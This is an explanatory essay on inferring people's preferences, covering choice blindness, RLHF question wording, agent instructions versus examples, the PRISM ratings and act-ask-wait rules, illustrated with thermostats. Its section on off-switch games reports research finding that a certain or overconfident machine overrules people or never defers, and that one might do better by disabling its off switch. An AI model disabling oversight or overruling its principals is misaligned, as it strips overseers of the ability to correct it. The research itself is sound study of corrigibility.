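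Some people may also notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people choosing between photographs or between faces, because pupils widen with surprise. People's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported a swap. The researchers conclude that people had noticed but hesitated to say so. Johansson had told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment ruled this out. The newer study gave people five seconds to look at each photograph before they spoke, and used no sleight of hand, so its swaps may have been easier to notice. It also had little data on some kinds of trial. In the first of its two experiments, only 11 people had usable data for swaps they didn't identify even afterwards.

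This dispute affects what we conclude about self-knowledge, but it matters less to a designer. Whether people overlook a mistake or are too polite to mention it, displaying "You like a cool flat" and relying on them to object is a poor way to check that the statement is true.

People have some insight into what influences them. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the AI summary, the customer reviews and the product description by how helpful they had been. In about two-thirds of cases, participants ranked the summary and the reviews in order of how much each had influenced their ratings. In another 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced their ratings more, and in only about 5% did they make the opposite mistake.

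Two-thirds is less impressive than it sounds because, by the researchers' figures, someone who always named the reviews would have done about as well. Helpfulness also differs from influence, since reviews that confirm what a shopper already thinks may be very helpful without changing the rating.

### Changing the question, or the person answering it

The wording of a question can change people's answers even when they fully understand the options. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a program on people's judgements, such as which of two options they prefer.) Participants first learned that each move lost a point, a coin gained one, and reaching the goal gained 50. They then compared pairs of short routes.

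Suppose one route picks up a coin but turns away from the goal, while another heads straight for the goal but hasn't reached it yet. The first has scored more points so far, but the second reflects better decisions. A program that learns from people's choices between such routes has to assume whether they are judging the points scored so far or the quality of the decisions.

The researchers asked each of three groups of nine people a different question. The neutral one was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the points standard. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" produced an even smaller shift towards the decisions standard, which could have been chance.

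In another version of the game, tunnels carried the car to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where each route ended up as well as the points it had scored. The only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions, which the researchers hadn't intended. Designers therefore can't assume that a new wording will have the effect they want.

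Two other methods worked better. In one, the screen displayed each route's points, or how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. In the other, the researchers trained people to work out one of these quantities and choose by it. Both methods clearly moved people's choices towards the standard the researchers had picked, and in most cases the program then learned the game's scoring better. Training carried over to a second game for points but not for the quality of decisions, perhaps because learning a harder calculation and then a new game had tired people out.

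Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that these methods change only how people express their underlying values, not the values themselves. This claim is reasonable in the game, because the researchers had taught everyone the values and could check what the program learned against them. In a real household, nobody has a known set of values to check against.

The same methods also pushed people towards either of two conflicting standards, so answers that fit a program's assumptions after people have been trained are no evidence that the assumptions were right. If a thermostat company trained its customers to judge heating schedules by cost alone, their answers would become consistent and easy to learn from, but a program that learned from them might set the heat too low for people who would gladly have paid for more.

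When someone has a clear preference but the question is ambiguous, a better question can improve the measurement. "What temperature do you prefer?" might mean the most comfortable temperature or the best one given the bill, and a designer could ask about each separately. When someone has no settled preference, the question may help create one. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people liked an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. If choosing has this effect, even a neutrally worded comparison can slightly change a person's preference.

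### Writing instructions or giving examples

Someone who wants an AI agent to make decisions for them can describe what they want or show the agent some of their own choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares these two methods in a study of 267 American adults.

Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The lotteries differed in the amounts of money they offered and the chances of winning them. Participants then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Next, they decided whether the agent should receive their choices or their instructions. Finally, they chose from 13 new but similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents.

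The researchers paid each person the result of one randomly chosen decision, which could be the person's own or an agent's. This avoided the problem with hypothetical questions, since a careless instruction could cost real money. The agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
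| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The person's choices were a better guide than their instructions, but only by three percentage points, which is less than half a decision out of 13. The gap looks larger when we compare each agent with one that knew nothing about the person, because instructions improved predictions by six points and choices by nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs of lotteries or from pairs designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. Easy pairs were less informative, because nearly everyone chooses the same way when one lottery is obviously better.

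The AI-written instructions show that words can convey these preferences nearly as well as examples. They were more than six times as long as the human ones and used the words "expected" and "value" much more often, where people wrote about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning. But when the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own.

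### Who gains from showing

Examples helped most when people's choices didn't follow a simple rule. Economists usually assume that people value a lottery by multiplying the value of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. The French economist Maurice Allais showed that people often violate this assumption. Here is one of the patterns that Ellis and Huang looked for, with invented prizes:

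- First choice: $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45.
- Second choice: a 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45.

The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. If u(x) is the value of winning $x to the person, and winning nothing is worth 0, then someone who takes the certain $30 has shown that u(30) > 0.8 × u(45). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(45), so they should choose the chance of $30 in the second choice too. Many people switch to the chance of $45.

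Each participant could show up to four reversals of this general kind, in either direction. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of the agent with instructions by about four points and that of the agent with examples by about two and a half. For people with all four, the agent with examples was therefore more accurate by about seven points.

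Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences are more complicated and so harder to put into words. A rule like "take the higher average unless it's very risky" fits in a sentence, but someone who also cares a great deal about the difference between certain and nearly certain has more to explain, and may never have noticed that they care about it.

People were poor at judging which method suited them. The examples worked better for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% had picked the better method, which is not significantly different from chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. The test was also hard, because one agent counted as better if it predicted a single extra decision out of 13, and nobody could reliably foresee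 such a small difference.

The experiment also favours examples by scoring both agents on how well they predict choices. Suppose a woman writes "always take the safer lottery" because she regrets her gambling, and then gambles again. The agent with her instructions is scored as wrong on that decision, although it did what she asked. However, the researchers excluded six people whose instructions contained nothing useful (one wrote "select A"), so instructions may do worse in ordinary use than they did in the experiment.

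The results also don't show that software should trust whatever behaviour it records. Participants chose deliberately between options they could see, with nothing else at stake. Clicks rarely meet all these conditions, and they can lead a feed away from the interests people state.

When an agent has both a user's instructions and examples of their past choices, which it follows partly depends on the model it runs on. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%.

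### Priorities, requests and reasons

Lotteries differ only in their prizes and probabilities, whereas AI answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined what people say they want from AI answers and what they reward, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. It includes 1,396 people who first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Each person then held about six conversations. In each one, up to four AI models answered the same opening message, and the person rated every answer out of 100.

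Length was one of the things people rewarded most, though the survey hadn't asked about it. Among answers to the same message, ratings rose by 5.6 points for each standard deviation of extra length. Lists and headings also raised ratings, and refusals lowered them.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. At first they used simple features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for factuality. On average, people who said they cared more about a quality did not reward its feature significantly more in their ratings. But these features were mostly poor measures. For instance, answers with more numerals and capitalised words hardly seemed more factual to readers.

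The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. This time, people's stated priorities did match their ratings. For example, people who cared especially about creativity tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. The match largely vanished when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, so it did not come only from good models seeming good at everything.

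| What people reported | What it predicted | What it did not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Which qualities they cared about most | Higher ratings for models that others saw as strong in those qualities | How much they rewarded length |
| Requests for shorter or longer answers | How much they rewarded length in other conversations | How much they rewarded length in the same conversation |
| Reasons for choosing an answer | How they rated that answer on the same quality | Much about its measured features, such as length |

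Requests about length were useful even when they came from earlier conversations. People who had asked for shorter answers later gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The software that searched people's comments for these requests missed about four in five and wrongly flagged some comments. The true link could therefore be stronger, though such errors can also distort a result in other ways.

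The reasons people give for their choices fit what the choice-blindness experiments suggest. A person might sincerely say that they chose an answer because it was factual. But longer answers also seemed more factual to people, and nobody is likely to say "I chose it because it was long". The stated reason then describes the person's impression fairly but doesn't explain well what produced it.

None of these reports helped much in predicting which answer someone would prefer next. A model based on everybody's ratings put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding the person's stated priorities made no detectable improvement. Adding their comments about length, formatting and refusals raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Adding which models they had preferred in the past raised it by the same amount, although that gain could have been chance. Improving the general model, without any personal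 information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

This seems to conflict with the lottery experiment, where 13 choices improved predictions by nine points over an agent that had no data on anyone's choices. The PRISM model, however, had already learned from hundreds of other people. People also differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but Chen and colleagues couldn't estimate one person's taste accurately from six conversations.

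### Questions that people can answer

People are probably most reliable when they report how they feel now. The woman in the office can answer "Are you cold?" without predicting anything, explaining herself or weighing one goal against another. But none of these experiments tested such answers directly, and she could still answer carelessly or too politely. We also can't tell from her answer what she would like done about it.

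For that, a concrete comparison is more useful, such as "Would you rather have 19 or 21 degrees this evening?" It works best when the options are real and different enough for her to care. If she can hardly tell them apart, she may be mostly guessing, and she may defend her choice as confidently as any other. Specific requests like "a bit cooler after lunch" are also informative, because they are about something the program can change.

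General priorities are a poor guide to specific settings. A customer who says "Comfort matters more to me than cost" may be right, but she could still want either 19 or 21 degrees. Her priority could help her choose between two heating programs if other customers had found one more comfortable and the other cheaper. Priorities proved useful in a similar way in PRISM. Her least reliable answers are likely to be her explanations of why she chose something and her predictions about a room she has never sat in.

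## When should a system act, ask or do nothing?

A program that guesses a woman wants a warmer room can turn up the heating, ask her first, or do nothing. People can usually answer a specific question about how they feel now, but the question interrupts them. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Two thresholds

Let p be the probability that she wants the room warmer, which the program might estimate from a shiver and from how many people in the building are cold. Let B be the benefit of warming the room if she wants that, L the loss from warming it if she doesn't, and c the cost to her of answering a question. Doing nothing counts as 0. If she answers truthfully and the program does as she says, the three options are worth, on average:

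act = pB − (1 − p)L

ask = pB − c

wait = 0

Asking secures the benefit B when she wants warmth and avoids the loss L when she doesn't, but the question imposes a burden c either way. So asking is better than waiting when p is above c / B. Acting is better than asking when the expected loss from a wrong guess, (1 − p)L, is smaller than c, which means p is above 1 − c / L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 4, L is 10 and c is 1. The program should then wait when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.9, and act when p is above 0.9.

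| Probability that she wants warmth | Value of acting | Value of asking | Value of waiting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | −6.78 | −0.08 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.625 | −1.25 | 1.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0 | Act |

The first two probabilities are the chances that a shivering person was cold in the two invented buildings discussed earlier. They are probably higher than the chances that the person wants a warmer room, because some cold people don't want one. But they show how the same shiver can justify asking a question in a badly heated building but doing nothing in a well heated one.

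Asking and waiting are nearly tied in the first row. If the annoyance of a question were set at 0.9 instead of 1, asking would be slightly better, and nobody can measure annoyance that precisely. The rule also requires accurate probabilities. A program that gives its guesses a 95% probability but is right only 80% of the time will act when it should have asked.

A larger benefit lowers the value of p at which the program should start asking, but it doesn't change the value at which the program should act without asking, because a truthful answer would secure the benefit anyway. If the person is a frail man whom the cold could harm, B might be 40. The program should then ask him when p is between 2.5% and 90%, and act without asking when p is higher. If he is asleep and can't answer, the program has to choose between acting and waiting, and it should act when p is above L / (B + L), or 20%.

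People don't always answer truthfully. Suppose the woman in the office gives the wrong answer one time in ten, perhaps out of politeness. Asking is then worth 0.9pB − 0.1(1 − p)L − c, and it is the best option only when p is between about 43% and 85%.

### Why a reversible action needs less certainty

A designer can often make wrong guesses less harmful, which may be easier than making them rarer. Suppose the program raises the temperature by only one degree and displays a button that cancels the change, which cuts L from 10 to 2. The upper threshold then falls from 0.9 to 0.5. When p is 0.625, acting is now worth 1.75 and asking 1.5, so the program should warm the room without asking. If L fell to 1, asking would never be the best option, and the program should act whenever p is above 0.2.

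This works only if the person notices the change and bothers to reverse it. People accepted most of the swapped answers in the choice-blindness experiments, and an office worker may put up with a warm room for an hour before she looks for the button. One degree may also help her less than three would, so B can fall along with L.

The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. If a man asks for an email to his landlady, the assistant should usually just write a draft, because he loses only a few seconds if the tone is wrong. But he can't take back a sent email, so it's worth asking before sending, even when the assistant is fairly sure he is happy with the draft.

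### LookOut and the cost of interruption

The rule above simplifies one from Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz was working on LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming emails and helped people schedule meetings. For each email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

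Horvitz gave acting, asking and doing nothing separate values depending on whether the user wants the service, so the thresholds can change with the situation. Opening an unwanted calendar is worse when the user is concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before doing it. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, and the program should act even at a lower probability that they want help. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves, without having to rate their annoyance numerically.

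Several of his 12 principles are about reducing the trouble a wrong guess causes. For example, if LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. If the user ignored a question from its animated character, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The length of the wait depended on how likely the user was to want help.

Horvitz also measured how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until people had probably finished reading. The paper describes how the program worked but doesn't report whether it saved anyone time, so it is better evidence that designers can build such a system than that people benefit from one.

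The burden of a question, c, also depends on how many the person has already answered. Asking can be the best option only if c is below BL / (B + L), which is about 2.9 with the original numbers. Suppose c is 1 for the woman's first question of the day and rises by 0.5 with each further question. By the fourth, c is 2.5, and asking is best only when p is between 62.5% and 75%. By the fifth, c is 3, so asking is never best. From then on, the program should act when p is above about 71% and otherwise wait.

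The program makes more unrequested changes when the user is tired, which may seem odd. At a p of 80%, it would ask her in the morning but act without asking in the afternoon. This follows from the assumption that an unwanted change is no worse for her in the afternoon. If an unwanted change also interrupts her, L rises along with c, and the program should leave her alone more often.

The simple rule can undervalue a question because it counts only today's benefit from the answer. If the woman says that she likes the room warmer every afternoon, the program might not need to ask again for the next ten afternoons. With that benefit counted, it should ask whenever p is between 2.5% and 99%. In the study of the CLIPR system, people also found that a short interview took less effort than continual requests for feedback. But if the program relies on one answer for ten afternoons, it can be wrong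 on all of them, especially if the weather changes.

### Finding a temperature in ten questions

A program can also ask fewer questions by choosing them well. Many earlier models of personal comfort needed a lot of answers from each person, more than 90 in one study. In *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints*, Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019) tried to find a person's favourite temperature with ten questions or fewer.

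The researchers asked each person whether they would prefer the office warmer or cooler, or were satisfied. They couldn't easily ask people to compare two temperatures, because the offices took about half an hour to warm up or cool down, and by then people were likely to have forgotten how the previous temperature felt.

The method treats each answer as the slope of a curve that shows how much the person likes each temperature. "Warmer" means the curve is still rising at the present temperature, "cooler" means it is falling, and "satisfied" means it is flat. The researchers also assumed that the curve has a single peak, so if someone wants it warmer at 21°C, the program can infer that they would also want it warmer at 20°C without testing that temperature.

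To choose the next temperature, the program calculates how much each one might improve on the best so far:

expected improvement = average of max(u(x) − best so far, 0)

Here u(x) is how much the person likes temperature x, and the average is over all the curves that still seem plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best temperature so far scores 5. By the program's estimates, 23°C would certainly score 5.5, while 25°C is equally likely to score 3 or 8. Both average 5.5, but the expected improvement is 0.5 for 23°C and 1.5 for 25°C, so the program tries 25°C. If 25°C scores 3, the program can go back to the temperature that scored 5.

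Six people tested the method in private offices in Indiana in October 2018. One wanted the room warmer at 21°C and 23.5°C and cooler at 26°C and 24.5°C, and was satisfied at 24°C. After these five answers, the program calculated a 95% probability that the person's favourite temperature was between 23.4°C and 24.7°C. By the researchers' count, three others needed six to eight answers.

The last two people answered all ten questions without showing a clear favourite temperature. The program's 95% range for one of them was 22.8°C to 26.8°C. The researchers concluded that these two had no strong preference, and that a single sharp peak in preference was the wrong assumption for them. This makes the imprecise result less of a problem, since someone who is happy anywhere between 23°C and 26°C doesn't need a precise estimate.

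The answers weren't always consistent. At 23.5°C, one person asked for a warmer room but commented, "I like the temperature". Another was satisfied at 22°C but later wanted it warmer at 22.5°C. The method allows for some such noise, particularly near the peak, where small changes matter least.

Six people are too few to show how well the method would work in general, and the researchers didn't check later whether people still liked the temperatures it had found. They compared it with choosing temperatures at random only in simulations, where every simulated person's preferences had a single peak. Asking the questions also took time and could cause discomfort. To ask about 28°C, the program had to heat the office to 28°C and leave someone in it for half an hour. That person reported feeling "slightly warm on forehead". The formula for choosing the next temperature doesn't account for this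 discomfort, although the researchers limited each change to three degrees.

They stopped asking after ten questions, or earlier if the person had been satisfied twice in a row and the expected improvement was very small or had stopped falling. They acknowledge that weighing the expected loss from stopping, as the act, ask or wait rule does, would be better, but say that such losses are hard to measure for comfort.

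The best kind of question also depends on the person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) illustrates this with a robot that can ask a person either to give a demonstration or to compare two options. If the robot wrongly assumes that the person is good at demonstrating, it learns the wrong lesson from a clumsy demonstration. If it expects clumsiness, it can ask for a comparison instead.

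### Machines that know they might be wrong

Researchers have studied when a machine that is only trying to help someone would choose to let that person overrule it. They use "assistance games", in which a person and a machine both score points according to the person's reward function, which the machine doesn't know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced the basic version in 2016. The machine has to learn what the person wants in order to score well, and the person has a reason to help it learn.

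Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a simple case in which a machine is considering an action but is uncertain of U, the action's value to a person. The machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Someone who always decides correctly will allow the action only if U is positive. Proposing it to them is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is better if U might be positive or negative.

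This is the rule from the start of the section with c set to 0. When the program calculates a 95% chance that the woman wants warmth, acting is worth 3.3 and letting her decide is worth 3.8. The difference comes from the 5% of cases in which she would stop it from making a mistake. If the program calculated a 100% chance, the two options would be worth the same, because it would predict that she would always agree.

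If a person sometimes decides wrongly, the machine has to weigh her mistakes against its own. When the machine is 95% confident in its choice, letting her decide is better if she is wrong 10% of the time, but worse if she is wrong more than about 12% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

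They also derived a formula for a machine whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × P(overrule)

Here s is how sharply the person's decision depends on U, averaged over the machine's belief, and P(overrule) is the chance that she goes against the machine's best guess. The first part grows as the machine becomes less certain. The second part is what the machine would lose, on average, if she overruled it at random. If her decision has nothing to do with what she wants, s is zero and the machine gains nothing by deferring. This would happen if a toddler hit the switch by accident, or if a program treated a shiver as permission to turn up the heating.

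A machine that is too unsure of what people want isn't much use to them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the game so that the machine first learns from a set of the person's choices, such as which of two risottos she prefers. The paper compares four ways of learning in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. The machine never let her decide when it used the method that keeps only a single best estimate of her preferences, but sometimes did when it used one of the three that also track the uncertainty in that estimate. Those three gave fairly similar results, even though two of them used rough approximations.

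Benavoli and colleagues also proved that if communication carries any penalty, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who is always right. They describe this as disabling the off switch, but in a thermostat it would just mean changing the temperature without asking. The simple rule gives the same result, because when a program is certain, the expected benefit of asking is zero, which is less than c.

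### When the model of the person is wrong

The safety of a machine that defers out of uncertainty depends on how accurately it models the person. If the woman is always right but the machine estimates that she is wrong 20% of the time, it will overrule her when it is 95% confident in its own judgement. If it is overconfident, at 99.9%, it will overrule her even if it estimates that she is wrong only 1% of the time.

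The opposite mistake is to expect too much of people. If a man can't work out the menu on his new thermostat, a program that assumes he can will infer that he likes the cold, as in the earlier example of the broken boiler. As it becomes more certain of this, it has less reason to offer him help with the menu.

The machine may also be unable to represent what the person cares about. According to *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a robot that deviates from a person's orders to help them can keep making mistakes indefinitely if its model leaves out something that matters to them. For example, a heating program with no concept of draughts may never learn why the woman by the window keeps overruling it.

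Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the off-switch game is also limited because the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn what she wants in some other way, it might do better by disabling the switch, finding out, and then deciding for itself.

### Is she choosing or teaching?

People who know that a machine is learning from them may behave differently. Suppose a household controls the heating by hand for a week so that a new thermostat can learn from it. A woman who wants 21°C might set it to 21°C, but she might also turn the heating off every time she goes out, even for ten minutes, to teach the thermostat that she hates wasting energy.

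Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish literal behaviour from pedagogic behaviour. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass, to show the robot that this is allowed.

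Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that grass is allowed, and the person then takes the pavement. If the robot assumes that she is literal, that probability falls to 33%, since she would take the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed. If it assumes that she is teaching, the probability falls to zero. If she is in fact just walking, a robot that assumed she was teaching becomes certain that grass is forbidden, though its evidence is weak.

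Milli and Dragan proved that the literal assumption is the safer one in any game where the person and the robot share the same score. From best to worst, the four combinations are:

1. The person teaches, and the robot assumes that she is teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot takes her literally.
3. The person acts literally, and the robot takes her literally.
4. The person acts literally, and the robot assumes that she is teaching.

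In the proof, the first combination is at least as good as the second, and the third at least as good as the fourth, because each robot responds best to the kind of person it expects. The second is at least as good as the third because someone teaching a literal robot is assumed to do no worse than someone who isn't trying to teach. This assumption fails if the person teaches badly.

They then used data from 60 people who moved around small grids in which tiles of each colour were either safe or cost points. Some people only had to score well, while others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. In line with the proof, assuming that people were teaching when they weren't did more harm than assuming that they weren't when they were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the one that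 assumed teaching, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the reason may be that people differ in how they teach. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal one for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When the researchers simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

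More elaborate codes are riskier. Hadfield-Menell describes a game in which a person who is still learning what they like uses their actions purely as signals to a robot. The pair can learn as well as possible if both use the same code, but there is no limit to how badly they can do if their codes differ.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more sophisticated theories about their teachers. A thermostat could do this easily by displaying what it will learn from a change, such as "21°C, this evening only", while the woman's hand is still on the dial.

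## How can designers test an inference against what people say?

To find out how often a program misreads people, a designer has to ask them what they want, including at moments when the program has detected nothing wrong. A woman who sees "21°C, this evening only" on her thermostat can correct it if it is wrong, but people only correct the mistakes they notice and care about, so counting corrections would miss the rest.

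People's answers are imperfect evidence too, so a test should ask questions they can answer well, such as "Would you like the room warmer now?"

### Asking after alerts and at random

Suppose a heating program raises an alert whenever it infers from a wristband that someone wants more warmth. A designer could test it in four steps:

1. The program records its guess, and how confident it is, before it asks anyone anything.
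2. It sends momentary prompts, which are short questions about how people feel right now, after some of the alerts and at some random moments without an alert.
3. Every prompt has the same wording and hides the guess.
4. The designer compares the answers with the recorded guesses.

Recording the guess first stops the designer from adjusting the program to fit the answers and then counting those answers as successes. Hiding the guess matters because people may go along with it, as they did with most of the swapped choices in the choice-blindness experiments. The program should also ask before it changes the temperature, so that people judge the room as it was when the program made its guess.

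Here is what the designer might find over 10,000 moments, with invented numbers:

| | Moments | Share who want warmth | Number who want warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 500 | 65% | 325 |
| No alert | 9,500 | 10% | 950 |
| Total | 10,000 | 12.75% | 1,275 |

The program is right in 65% of its alerts, so its precision is 65%. But it detects only 325 of the 1,275 cases in which someone wants warmth, so its recall is about 25%. If the designer had sent prompts only after alerts, the precision would have looked quite good and the designer would not have seen the 950 missed cases. The designer might even have raised the threshold for alerts to improve precision, and so missed more people.

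The problem would not show up in overall accuracy either. The program is right at 8,875 of the 10,000 moments, or 89%, but a program that never raised an alert would be right at 87% of them.

The designer doesn't need to ask 10,000 questions, which would annoy people. Suppose the program sends prompts after 100 alerts and at 200 quiet moments, and people say they want warmth at 20 of the quiet moments. The estimate that people want warmth at 10% of quiet moments then has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the program's recall is probably between 20% and 36%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the program misses most cases.

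The designer has to weight each answer by the number of moments it represents, which is five for an answer after an alert and 47.5 for an answer at a quiet moment. In this sample, 85 of the 300 people want warmth, so adding the two sets of answers together without weights would give 28%, more than double the true figure.

Unanswered prompts can also distort the result. If people who want warmth are twice as likely to answer as people who don't, the true share at quiet moments is about 5% instead of 10%, and the program's recall is about 39%.

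### Checking the program's confidence

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. To check it, the designer groups all the moments when the program gave, for example, a probability of about 90% that a person wanted warmth, and calculates how often the person did.

Suppose the answer is 70%. With the invented values from the discussion of when to act, the program should change the temperature without asking only if the probability is above 90%. At a true probability of 70%, acting is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, slightly worse than doing nothing, while asking is worth 1.8. The designer could fix this by making the program treat its "90%" as 70%, without improving the sensor.

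A program can be well calibrated without being useful. In this example, one that gave a probability of 12.75% at every moment would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish one person from another.

A program can also work well on average and badly for some people. Here are the same 10,000 moments, divided by age:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Moments | 8,000 | 2,000 |
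| Moments when the person wants warmth | 875 | 400 |
| Alerts | 450 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 285 | 40 |
| Precision | 63% | 80% |
| Recall | 33% | 10% |

A designer who checked only the alerts would conclude that the program works best for older people, even though it misses nine in ten of the times they want warmth. A program that relies on shivering could easily have a similar problem, since older people seem to produce less heat that way.

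To check results by group, the designer needs to know who belongs to each group and get enough answers from every group. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news service that asks its users about their personal characteristics in a rotating weekly survey, partly so that researchers can check whether its recommendations are fair. The paper also reports that very few users engaged with the surveys, although the team tried to keep them short.

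### Why people touched the thermostat

Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, used both kinds of prompt in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts. They wanted to learn why people adjust their homes, not to test a program's guesses. The reasons matter to electricity companies because some turn down customers' air conditioning when demand is high, and many customers turn it back up.

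The adults in each home received prompts on their phones after thermostat changes and at random times, and could also start a survey themselves. The questions covered whether they wanted to be warmer or cooler, what they had done in the past hour that might affect how warm they felt, and why. The researchers designed each survey to take less than ten seconds. They sent no more than eight a week, and none at night or within 15 minutes of someone coming home.

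They collected 528 surveys, of which 220 included a reason. They sorted the reasons into 12 categories, sometimes putting one answer into several. These were the most common, along with money:

| Reason | Number of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling too hot or cold | 118 | "Too hot in here" |
| Conditions outdoors | 36 | The sun was setting |
| Another person | 19 | "Wife" |
| Routine | 18 | "Waking up" |
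| Another practical aim | 17 | "Wanted to hear a Zoom call" |
| Unclear | 14 | "Windows opened" |
| Money | 1 | "Cost of electricity" |

The researchers counted at least one reason other than heat or cold in 47% of the answers. That may be a little high, because some of the answers about conditions outdoors were about hot weather. The reasons also apply to everything people had done in the past hour, such as closing the blinds, so they don't show what share of thermostat changes had nothing to do with comfort. Still, a program will sometimes be wrong if it assumes that whoever changes the thermostat wants a different temperature, because some people, like the man who answered "Wife", may already be comfortable.

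People may have paid attention to their bills even though money came up only once. Someone who worries about the bill may keep the heating low all winter and never give cost as the reason for a particular change.

People also reported using a portable heater in answer to random prompts, but never in answer to prompts sent after thermostat changes, perhaps because someone who has switched on a heater has less reason to touch the thermostat. The number of cases seems to have been small, since the researchers describe the difference as not significant. But if the pattern is real, asking questions only after thermostat changes would miss some of the people who were cold.

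These results are preliminary and come from volunteers in mild autumn weather. The paper is inconsistent about whether people were more or less likely to have changed their clothes or activity before adjusting the thermostat, so this comparison is best ignored.

### The visiting daughter

A learning thermostat has to infer why someone changed the temperature and how long that reason will last. The first Nest thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, took about a week to build a heating and cooling schedule from its owners' changes, and then kept updating it. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had a Nest. Ten of them also kept diaries for three weeks.

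One man told the researchers in February 2012 that his Nest thermostat understood what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of removing it. "We don't live by the clock," he said. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family had turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat had then learned to do the same every day.

The thermostat had correctly inferred that somebody wanted the house cooler, but it was wrong about who wanted this and for how long. The temperature changes alone couldn't have shown either, because a guest who dislikes heat can produce exactly the same record for several days as a resident's new habit.

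The thermostat also inferred from a lack of movement that nobody was home. A man working at home noticed it getting hot and found that the temperature had reached about 27°C because the thermostat had switched to its "away" setting. He turned the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat every hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty house. Four of the ten households with diaries had wasted energy because the thermostat failed to detect that they were out.

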